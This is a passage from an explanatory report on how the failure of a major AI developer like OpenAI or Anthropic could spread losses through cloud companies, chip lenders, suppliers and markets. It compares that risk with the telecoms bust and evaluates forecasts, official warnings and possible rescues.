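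Cloud companies are also taking on more debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), citing the Bank of England's November review, reports that five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. According to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, the Bank put the largest cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, which include leases and guarantees not recorded as debt, at a total of more than $4 trillion. Most of these commitments would remain payable if one developer failed, so the $4 trillion measures how much the cloud companies have put at risk on AI, not how much they would lose.

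The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The Bank warned that because money for AI investment comes from so many sources, and some of the arrangements are opaque, financial firms may not know how much they stand to lose.

### From a missed payment to lower share prices

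If a large developer stops paying for its computing, the cloud companies and the owners of leased chips lose that monthly income but still owe interest, rent and electricity bills. A company with many customers can cover the shortfall for a while, but if a company exists only to lease chips to one developer, its lenders or its guarantor have to step in almost at once.

The owners then look for new tenants for the idle data centres. If they can't find any, they or their lenders try to sell the chips. Broadcom makes the chips in these two deals to Google's design, and relatively few companies write software for them. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA therefore thinks these chips would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's. Heavy selling lowers the value of all similar chips, including those that secure loans to healthy companies.

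The effect on other firms then depends on the lenders' losses and capital. Suppose a lender has lent 10 against chips worth 12.5. The collateral covers the loan until the chips lose more than a fifth of their value. If the borrower defaults after the chips have lost 40%, they sell for 7.5 and the lender loses 2.5. A lender with capital of 2 would fail, while one with capital of 20 would lose an eighth of it and stay in business.

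A guarantee like the one in Broadcom's second deal would not cover this loss. Broadcom has promised to make up the difference if the chips sell for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, which would be 7.25 here, and the chips in this example sell for 7.5. If they lost 60% of their value and sold for 5, the guarantor would pay 2.25, and the lenders would lose 2.75 instead of 5. Senior lenders, who put up about 69% of the money in that deal, would be repaid in full in both cases. The junior lenders would bear the whole loss, up to nearly 90% of what they had lent. The firm most likely to fail is therefore a junior lender with little capital and much of its money in loans like these.

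The loan's repayment schedule also matters, because chips lose value quickly. The table assumes that they lose a quarter of their remaining value each year even without a crisis. One loan of 10 is repaid at 2 a year, and the other in a single payment at the end.

| Years after purchase | Value of the chips | Still owed, if repaid steadily | Still owed, if repaid at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 10 | 10 |
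| 1 | 9.4 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 4 | 10 |

The collateral always covers the first loan, though only narrowly, and stops covering the second within a year. Nobody knows how fast AI chips lose value. The Bank of England noted in July that shortages and demand for older chips point to longer lives, while rapid improvements in new chips point to shorter ones. It also found that most debt for AI had so far paid for buildings and their equipment, often over more than ten years. A building can outlast the chips inside it, but a data centre that can't power or cool the latest chips loses value too.

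A major AI developer's failure would cause losses at its lenders, making new loans scarcer, and leave cloud companies with spare computing, giving them reason to invest less. In mid-2026, financial analysts expected the five big cloud companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2028. If the companies cut that by a quarter, chipmakers, builders and electrical suppliers would lose more than $250 billion of sales in a year. The cut could do more damage than the developer's unpaid loans, because it would also affect suppliers that never dealt with the developer.

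Share prices would fall long before those sales did. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a 30% fall in their shares would take about 15% off the index even if no other share moved. The Bank of England has modelled a harsher case, in which American shares fall by 45% over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe rates. British output falls by 2.2 percentage points, with about half of the fall caused by higher borrowing costs and 36% by lower share prices. The Bank judged that British banks would withstand this because they had passed tests with worse economic conditions.

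That scenario begins with investors losing confidence in AI's profits, not with a bankruptcy, so it estimates the effect of a common shock. It also assumes that government bond markets work normally throughout, and the Bank said the consequences could have been more serious otherwise.

A real fall in share prices in November 2026 was less damaging. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week, nearly four times Anthropic's value at its offer price. The Bank found little effect on other markets, although some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling shares to reduce their borrowing. Large losses for shareholders also did not spread far after technology shares fell in 2001 and 2002. However, the 2026 fall is weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer also stopped paying its bills.

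### Why an AI developer is not like a bank

An AI developer has no depositors and little overnight debt, so it is unlikely to fail within days as Silicon Valley Bank did. Anthropic's suppliers can demand $70.7 billion over a year. At the end of September, Anthropic had nearly twice that amount, $131.8 billion, in cash and short-term investments. Its share sale and its partners' investment later raised $107.3 billion together, most of which went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders.

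A developer's bankruptcy would also be more orderly than Long-Term Capital Management's would have been. The developer's suppliers, unlike the fund's trading partners, would mostly have to wait for a court to settle their claims, and the court could let the company keep running while it sold its business. Nobody uses a developer to hold savings or make payments, so its failure would not in itself stop money from moving.

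A major AI developer could still suffer something like a slow bank run. Many of Anthropic's customers pay for each use and could switch to a competitor within days or weeks. Skilled staff could leave just as quickly. Suppliers worried about not being paid might demand payment in advance. A developer that still needed new money from investors every year would be in trouble as soon as they refused. Any of these could cause cash that looked sufficient for two years to run out in a few months.

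The more dangerous short-term borrowing is by hedge funds, which have borrowed more to buy shares, and by smaller companies that rent out chips, which have borrowed heavily to buy them. CoreWeave, the best known of these chip-rental companies, had contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion by late 2025. A firm like this can lose a large customer just as a lender demands money. If an AI developer failed, the lenders to its suppliers would therefore play the role that depositors play in a bank run.

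These lenders would have more time than Lehman's did to assess their losses, and officials would have more time to arrange a rescue. But the eventual loss could be just as large. A later failure could also do more harm, because much of the lending is new. AI companies' outstanding debts were modest at the start of 2026, according to the Bank of England, but JPMorgan estimates that AI chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years.

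### Losing to rivals or running out of demand

The damage would depend heavily on why the developer failed. Suppose AI developers rent 100 units of computing in total, and one that rents 40 goes bankrupt because its customers prefer a competitor's models. The customers still want AI, so competitors need more computing and can take over some of the 40 idle units. Chips keep most of their value, and lenders lose little. Competitors may even gain, as airlines did when another airline went bankrupt.

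However, the competitors might not need all 40 units. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the failed developer split its costs similarly, its paying customers would bring only about 11 of the 40 units of work. Another 26 units would stay idle unless competitors wanted to train more or larger models of their own. They probably would in today's market, since Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded the computing it can get. It would still be harder to find users for chips of an unusual design.

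In the other case, the developer fails because businesses find AI less useful, or more expensive, than everyone expected. Total demand falls from 100 units to 60, and nobody wants the spare 40. Chip prices fall everywhere, and other developers struggle to pay for the computing they ordered. Most of this is a common shock, but the bankruptcy adds some contagion, mainly through forced sales of chips and frightened lenders. Rescuing the first firm to fail would stop those sales for a while but would not restore demand.

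A developer could also fail while demand was still growing, if it had ordered too much computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once delivered, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. If revenue doubled and then stopped growing, Anthropic would have a real business but be unable to afford these deals. Suppliers would have strong reasons to accept lower payments rather than force a bankruptcy, because they would be better off with a customer that pays 70% of its bill than with an empty data centre.

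In the first days after a failure, lenders might not know which of these had happened. They could mistake a failure caused by competition for a sign of weak demand for AI, and refuse to lend to healthy firms. Chip rental prices and the surviving developers' revenue would help to tell the cases apart. Steady rental prices and a jump in competitors' sales would suggest that customers had switched developers, while a fall in both would suggest a problem across the industry.

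### Customers cut off from a service

Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A company that relies on one developer's model to write software or answer customers could lose that service even if it has no money at risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, so some customers might keep access through them. Others could switch models, but they would have to rewrite instructions, repeat their tests and, in some industries, satisfy regulators again.

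A bankruptcy would probably give customers weeks or months to do this, but a cyberattack or technical failure might give them no warning. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that in November the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason for financial firms not to rely on a single provider. If many banks use the same supplier, its failure can disrupt all of them at once, even if none of them has lent it money.

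Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, modelled an attack of this kind on an artificial banking system with 60 AI suppliers and 220 banks. The average bank used about 11 suppliers, and the most popular supplier served 194 banks. Each simulation began with one compromised supplier and repeated these steps:

1. The attack may spread to other suppliers that serve the same banks, until the suppliers fix the weakness.
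2. Banks that use a compromised supplier may become impaired. The chance is higher for banks that depend more on AI.
3. Losses then pass between banks much as in the simulations of unpaid debts, except that a badly impaired bank can harm its lenders before it fails.

In Leytes's 150 simulations, attacks that began at the least important suppliers typically caused almost no loss. Attacks that began at the most important suppliers caused average losses about 8.3 times as large as attacks on the middle group, although the top suppliers were only about 3.1 times as critical in the model. Losses grow faster than a supplier's importance because an attack on a widely used supplier weakens many banks at once, and those banks then harm one another.

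The result follows largely from assumptions that nobody has checked against a real attack. Leytes invented the data, tuned part of it so that the most critical tenth of suppliers caused cascades about a third of the time, and warned against reading any number as a forecast. It is also unclear why an attack on one supplier should spread to another because both serve the same bank. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells fraud-detection software to banks, and so has an interest in the subject. The model is more useful for identifying what supervisors would need to know, such as how many banks share each supplier and how quickly each bank could work without it.

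Character.AI, an AI company that let users talk to invented characters, has already gone bankrupt. It was once valued at more than $1 billion. Google hired its founders and licensed its technology in 2024, and Character.AI later faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

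There is no sign that Character.AI's failure brought down another firm. But the company was tiny compared with OpenAI or Anthropic, and it failed during a boom, when other companies wanted any computing it gave up, so its failure is almost no evidence about how a larger developer's failure would affect chip prices or lenders. It is better evidence about the effect on customers. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would keep running under its new owner, as a court-supervised sale is meant to ensure.

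Forty-two state attorneys general objected to Character.AI's sale of users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Under the winning bid, the buyer gets users' data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. Businesses that had sent confidential documents to a failed developer could face the same problem, since its creditors might want to sell its records.

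## How much weight do today's forecasts about AI developers deserve?

Forecasters disagree sharply about what would follow if OpenAI or Anthropic failed, and almost none give a probability or a deadline. Readers can still check the forecasters' reasons against later events and against the telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002, which resembles the AI boom more closely than Lehman's last months do. Judged this way, warnings of heavy losses for suppliers and shareholders deserve more weight than warnings of a general panic.

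### Warnings about OpenAI

Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, said in November 2025 that the boom in AI shares would most likely end with "the implosion of OpenAI". Investors would then have "nowhere to hide", he warned, because ten companies made up 40% of the S&P 500 (Lichtenberg, *Scott Galloway warns of ‘nowhere to hide’ in markets*, 2025). If those ten lost half their value, the index would fall by 20% even if every other share held steady. But the S&P 500 fell by almost half between March 2000 and October 2002 without a banking panic, so Galloway could be right about share prices even if contagion didn't spread among lenders.

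A month later, two other forecasters described how the damage might spread. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, said that in an OpenAI crisis "this whole interlocking structure just freezes solid", according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*. Daleep Singh, a former White House official who heads economic research at the investment firm PGIM, thinks Microsoft and Meta buy chips partly because they fear being left behind, and would lose this fear if OpenAI stumbled. In his account, chip orders would then drop, and perhaps half of the AI investment lifting American growth would stop. Chips also secure billions of dollars of loans, so falling chip prices would leave lenders with too little collateral.

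The link between chip prices and loans is sound, but Singh's first step depends on why OpenAI fails. If its customers had moved to Google or Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta might become even more afraid of falling behind. His account fits a failure caused by weak demand for AI much better than one caused by competition.

Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, made the most specific claim. If OpenAI went bankrupt tomorrow, he said on a podcast, "I think the US economy would go into recession immediately." Asianet Newsable reports that he was not predicting a bankruptcy and thought a major AI downturn could bring a bad recession, but nothing comparable to 2008.

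Singh's estimate allows a rough check on the word "immediately". Suppose AI investment is running at $800 billion a year and half of it stops. The lost $400 billion would be about 1.25% of American output, which is roughly $32 trillion a year. If half of the $400 billion would have been spent on imported chips and servers, the direct domestic loss would be about 0.6% of output. An economy growing at 2% a year could lose that much and still grow. An immediate recession would therefore need another shock, such as a fall in share prices that made wealthy households spend less. That is plausible, but it depends on how investors react as well as on how much OpenAI buys.

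In July 2026 the technology critic Ed Zitron wrote that OpenAI's failure would be "the AI era's Lehman Brothers moment". *OpenAI's failure would be the Lehman Brothers of the AI bubble* (Tolomia, 2026) summarises his reasons. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, and by Zitron's count it had promised about $748 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. He argues that if OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle and the chip-rental company CoreWeave would lack the cash to service their own debts.

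Zitron's argument about Oracle is well supported. The rating agency S&P had cut Oracle to the lowest investment grade and named OpenAI as a key risk. One more cut would turn Oracle's bonds into junk and set off a fire sale, because some funds and insurers have rules that limit how much junk they can hold. This could happen without OpenAI going bankrupt.

Zitron's broader claim, that the whole AI industry depends on OpenAI, has held up poorly. He argued that Anthropic existed only because of the mythology around OpenAI and faced the same financial pressures. Anthropic has kept growing and has since sold shares to the public, so Amazon and Google would keep a very large customer if OpenAI alone failed. But because of that growth, Anthropic's failure could now do great harm too.

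### Reassurances that relied on cash

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that if the company failed, others would keep serving customers and "the ecosystem and economy would be fine". He had an interest in saying so, since he was denying that OpenAI wanted government protection. His argument also depends on the failure being caused by competition. If OpenAI failed because businesses had stopped paying for AI, those other companies would be short of customers too.

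Other reassurances relied on the wealth of the companies paying for the boom. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that shareholders' money, rather than loans, was paying for most of the boom. A fall in AI shares therefore need not spread to the financial system, according to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish news report. In December Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that AI companies, unlike the dotcom companies of the 1990s, had positive cash flow and were not built on hope alone, though not all of them would win (TVN24's *Wielki bank obawia się bańki i ostrzega przed "gwałtowną korektą"*, in Polish).

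Both men gave a checkable reason, and it has since weakened. By October 2026 the largest cloud companies were issuing 10% of the world's new investment-grade corporate bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024. Bailey himself pointed out in July that their free cash flow, the money left after investment, was declining. In *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (Bailey, 2026) he said this made them more dependent on borrowing again on easy terms. He added that if AI borrowing grew as expected, a shock that left AI companies struggling to repay could affect borrowing conditions worldwide.

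Cash still protects the cloud companies' own lenders, but it does nothing for the lenders to a small company that rents chips to one customer.

None of the six people in the table gave a probability. The last column lists what each would have to add before anyone could score the forecast after a failure.

| Forecaster | What would follow OpenAI's failure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Galloway | Investors would have nowhere to hide | Size of the fall in shares, deadline |
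| Kedrosky | The network of AI deals would freeze | A measure of "freezing", deadline |
| Singh | Up to half of AI investment would stop, and lenders would lose money | Size of the lenders' losses, deadline |
| Zitron | The whole stock market would fall violently | Size of the fall, deadline |
| Eisman | An immediate recession, milder than 2008 | Only an agreed test of recession |
| Altman | The economy would be fine | What counts as "fine" |

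### Is the danger in shares or in debt?

An October 2026 essay in Social Europe separates the risk from AI shares from the risk from AI debt, which Galloway and Zitron treat together. Falling AI shares would cut spending and hurt specialist funds, but the essay finds little evidence that banks and insurers are heavily exposed to them. The greater danger is debt. Data centres cost more to build than the companies behind them can cover with spare cash, so the companies borrow from private credit funds, which get most of the money they lend from pension funds, insurers and university endowments.

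The essay describes several ways losses could spread. Private credit firms have bought insurance companies and can fill the insurers' portfolios with these loans. If an insurer failed, state guarantee funds would collect money from healthy insurers to protect policyholders, which would pass part of the loss to firms that had made no bad loans. Private credit firms also borrow from commercial banks against their loans. They increasingly package loans into bonds with different levels of risk, and outsiders don't know who holds the medium-risk ones.

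This is a better guide to contagion than the warnings about share prices, because it identifies who would have to pay. But it doesn't estimate the amounts, and its author admits that there is too little public information to judge how close a crisis might be. It also understates the risk from shares. Since 2024, hedge funds' equity positions and loans to buy shares have together grown from 10% to about 15% of the output of advanced economies, according to Realtid. In July 2026, losses on AI shares forced the hedge fund Situational Awareness to sell holdings after its lenders demanded more collateral. Investors who borrow to buy shares can spread losses much as LTCM did, though no panic followed the July sales.

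### How official judgements have changed

Central banks and the IMF have become more worried over the past year. In January 2026 three BIS economists wrote in *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to financial stability from the boom "appear moderate" (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026). They added that the boom would last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings, and that share prices had run far ahead of debt prices. By June the BIS was warning about the flow of AI money through loosely regulated private credit, according to *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026).

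In September, Frank Smets, the BIS's head of economic analysis, said the AI boom was showing "growing signs of vulnerability", though he saw "no signs of stress" overall. He was most concerned about the rapid rise in debt and about opaque off-balance-sheet deals, according to The Standard's *BIS says global market AI momentum showing signs of vulnerability*. Private credit to technology firms had grown from about $22 billion in 2010 to over $1 trillion in 2025, and its share of all private credit had risen from 22% to 44%. A BIS bulletin in October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), notes that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements now fund a rising share of AI investment.

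The IMF came closest to describing how one developer's trouble would spread. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) reviewed 14 circular deals since 2023, in which a supplier puts money into an AI company that promises to buy the supplier's products. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue, or about 68 cents of funding for every dollar of promised sales. If the AI company got into trouble, the supplier would lose expected sales and the value of its investment together, and the debt in those deals would become riskier.

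The IMF judged that a fall in AI shares, a jump in government borrowing costs and a major cyberattack would not necessarily threaten the financial system on their own, but could if other weaknesses amplified them. It did not say how likely this was. Its stress test combined an AI slowdown with trouble in bond markets. MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* reports that banks' capital held up well overall, but that banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with "weak" capital, up from 18% in the 2025 test.

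The Bank of England has described another route, through government debt. In June, its Financial Policy Committee reasoned that disappointment about AI could lower growth forecasts. Investors might then doubt that heavily indebted governments could repay and charge them more to borrow (Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026)). None of the six forecasters in the table mentioned this route. But it would take a loss of confidence in AI as a whole, so it is more a common shock than an effect of one bankruptcy.

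In November the Bank said that the growth of AI finance was making stress in one area more likely to spread to another. Its most direct statement about single companies, quoted in Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), was that "stress at individual firms can affect financing conditions for similar projects". Some private credit funds had already become choosier about lending to data centres. Milliken and Seers report that Katharine Braddick, a deputy governor, called preparing for a loss of confidence in AI "a very live part of our supervision".

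On the same day, the Bank set out plans to lower some British lenders' capital requirements. It presumably would not have done so if it had expected an AI downturn to threaten those lenders soon, although it had other reasons, such as encouraging them to lend more. The plans are useful evidence of the Bank's expectations because loosening its rules before a crisis would be embarrassing, whereas a central bank risks little by issuing warnings.

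These official judgements deserve more weight than the commentators' on how losses would spread, because central banks and the IMF see more data and explain their reasoning. They deserve less weight as forecasts, because "more likely" gives no probability and is consistent with either outcome. They also mostly describe a general fall in AI's prospects rather than OpenAI's bankruptcy.

### The telecoms bust

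AI developers have more in common with the telephone and internet companies of the late 1990s than with Lehman. Those companies borrowed to build networks before they had the customers to fill them, and some of their suppliers lent them the money to buy equipment. Lehman is a poor comparison because it borrowed overnight and its lenders could stop lending at once.

Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment, had promised its customers up to $8.1 billion of loans and guarantees by September 2000, equal to about a quarter of its annual sales. One customer was Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend Winstar another $90 million, and Winstar went bankrupt within weeks. Winstar's trouble hurt Lucent, as the IMF fears could happen to suppliers in AI, but Lucent's caution also pushed Winstar into bankruptcy. Lucent lost more than $16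 billion that year and cut over half its workforce in the following years. It survived until it merged with a French rival, Alcatel, in 2006.

The largest failures came later. Global Crossing, which had laid fibre-optic cables under the oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, America's second-largest long-distance telephone company, followed in July with about $41 billion of debt, after admitting that it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. It had $107 billion of assets, which made it the largest American bankruptcy until Lehman's. Its bondholders eventually got back about 36 cents on the dollar.

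In July 2002 Michael Powell, who chaired the American telecoms regulator, told Congress that the industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value and 500,000 jobs. Most of these losses came from a common shock. Companies had built far more capacity than anyone needed, and prices had collapsed. Global Crossing had gone bankrupt six months before WorldCom.

Banks as a whole did well. WorldCom had borrowed $2.65 billion from a group of banks two months before it failed, but American commercial banks made a record profit of about $90 billion in 2002. Eleven insured banks failed that year, all small. The recession of 2001 was mild and had ended before Enron or WorldCom went bankrupt. Investors became warier of corporate bonds for some months, so the failures probably made borrowing more expensive for other companies.

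Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan offered an explanation in a London speech in September 2002. Telecoms companies had borrowed more than $1 trillion worldwide between 1998 and 2001, and he thought defaults on this scale would once have caused severe distress. This time, much of the loss had fallen on insurers, pension funds and others who did not rely on short-term borrowing.

The Social Europe essay warns about these same kinds of investors. Greenspan's reasoning suggests that they are the right people to hold risky loans, because their customers can't all demand their money at once. But AIG was an insurer too, and in 2008 it ran short of cash because its contracts obliged it to hand over collateral as prices fell. The danger from AI loans therefore depends on whether anyone can force their holders to find cash early. Banks that lend to private credit funds probably can, and so can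 some life insurance and annuity customers, by cashing in their policies. Regulators would need to know how much of the AI debt is held by investors who face such demands.

Other differences from 2002 make the telecoms precedent less reassuring:

- **Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. In 2026 rates have been rising, and 14 of 33 major central banks raised theirs between the second quarter and October.
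- **Supplier guarantees.** Lucent's promises to customers came to about a quarter of a year's sales. Broadcom's guarantees on Anthropic's chips could exceed a full year's.
- **The assets.** Unused fibre kept its value as a working cable for decades, and later buyers picked it up cheaply. AI chips may be out of date within a few years.

The $1 trillion that telecoms companies borrowed was about 3% of annual world output at the time, equivalent to roughly $3.5 trillion today. The big cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments come to more than $4 trillion. The two totals measure different things, but on these figures the AI boom is not obviously too large to compare with the telecoms boom.

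A forecaster relying on this precedent would expect several similar companies to fail, suppliers to shrink sharply and shareholders to lose a great deal, but few banks to fail. Eisman's forecast of a recession milder than 2008 comes closest, although the telecoms failures came after the 2001 recession had ended and did not cause it. Altman's forecast of "fine" would have been right for the banks in 2002 but wrong for the half a million people who had lost their jobs. Zitron's Lehman comparison fits least well. But this is only one precedent, and a forecaster who chose the American mortgage lenders of 2007 would expect much worse.

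### Would the government step in?

Any forecast of contagion also depends on what the government would do. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal "backstop" could help pay for data centres. Many people took this as a request for a bailout. Friar soon said OpenAI was not seeking one, and Altman denied having or wanting government guarantees. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout, because America had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed.

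Singh also doubts that the government would step in. His forecast and Altman's contradict each other, but they are directly comparable because both are about a failure without a rescue. Most of the other forecasters don't say whether they assume a rescue, and that assumption can matter as much as the economics. Suppose two forecasters agree that an OpenAI failure has a 40% chance of bringing down other large companies without a rescue and a 10% chance with one. If the first thinks a rescue has a 30% chance, her overall estimate should be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%. If the second thinks a rescue has an 80% chance, his should be 16%.

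Officials' promises not to rescue a firm are weak evidence that they won't, as their reversal over AIG in 2008 showed. But an AI developer would be harder to rescue than AIG was. Since 2010, American law has barred the Federal Reserve from creating an emergency loan for a single company, so it could lend only through a programme open to many firms. The FDIC's exception for failures that threaten the financial system covers banks, not AI developers. A direct rescue would probably need money from Congress or an arrangement like the one in August 2025, when the government converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%.

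In August 2026, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the companies might never make a lasting profit, because models go out of date within months and Chinese and open-source competitors give similar ones away. Because the companies' products would still be useful to the public, they wanted the government to turn the research side into national laboratories and run the computing side like a public utility, without paying off executives or investors.

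The condition in the title of Schneier and Sanders's proposal has not come true for Anthropic, whose share sale in November found plenty of buyers, and OpenAI has put off its own sale until 2027. But the proposal shows why "rescue" is too vague a word for a forecast. Nationalisation on these terms would keep the service running for customers while wiping out shareholders such as SoftBank. Suppliers could do well or badly. Schneier and Sanders want to limit the computing used for training to what benefits the public. Training, research and internal use take about two thirds of Anthropic's computing, so a public owner that halved them would need a third less computing. Suppliers that had built data centres for that work would still lose a large part of their expected income.

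### Questions that could be scored

Few people have put a number on any of this. In May 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 5% chance that OpenAI would go bankrupt before 2027, but that may overstate what traders believed. A trader who bet against bankruptcy paid 95 cents and, if he was right, would collect a dollar seven and a half months later. At 4% annual interest, 95 cents would have grown to about 97.4 cents by then. A trader who thought the chance of bankruptcy was 2.6% would therefore expect to earn no more from the bet than from interest, and would have little reason to push the price lower.

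The bet between Remmelt and Marcus on an AI crash also ends this month. Marcus, who thought a crash very unlikely, is almost certain to get the better score, because Anthropic's revenue is now more than a hundred times the level that would count towards a crash.

The questions below are about contagion, which neither the bet nor the Polymarket price covers. A "void" question does not count towards anyone's score.

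| Question | How to settle it | Void if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 31 December 2027, will OpenAI or Anthropic file for bankruptcy, or be more than 60 days late with a payment of at least $1 billion? | Court records, or statements by the developer or its supplier | Never |
| 2. If so, within six months, will another company with over $10 billion of assets file for bankruptcy or receive a government rescue, and will the filing or the officials name the developer's failure as a cause? | Court filings, official announcements | Neither developer fails |
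| 3. If a company that rents out AI chips and owes at least $1 billion files for bankruptcy by 31 December 2027, will the average yield on bonds of five rivals, chosen in advance, rise within 30 days by at least 2 percentage points more than yields on other bonds with the same rating? | Bond prices | No such company fails |

The second question comes closest to what Singh, Zitron and Altman disagree about. American companies that file for bankruptcy usually tell the court why they failed, which helps to separate contagion from a common shock, though a badly run company may blame someone else. Counting a rescue of another company as contagion avoids an untestable forecast but also counts unnecessary rescues. Forecasters should give one probability for the case where the government helps the developer within 30 days and another for the case where it doesn't.

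The second question will probably be void. If a developer has a 5% chance of failing, the question would be scored only one time in twenty. The third question is more likely to be scored, because small chip-rental companies have borrowed heavily and depend on few customers. It would also test the Bank of England's claim that one firm's trouble affects lending to similar projects.

Answers to the first two questions can also show when people disagree less than they seem to. Someone who gives OpenAI a 5% chance of failing by the end of 2027, and a 40% chance of bringing down another large company if it does, thinks there is a 2% chance of both. That person could honestly warn that OpenAI's failure might be disastrous and also say that such a disaster probably won't happen by then.
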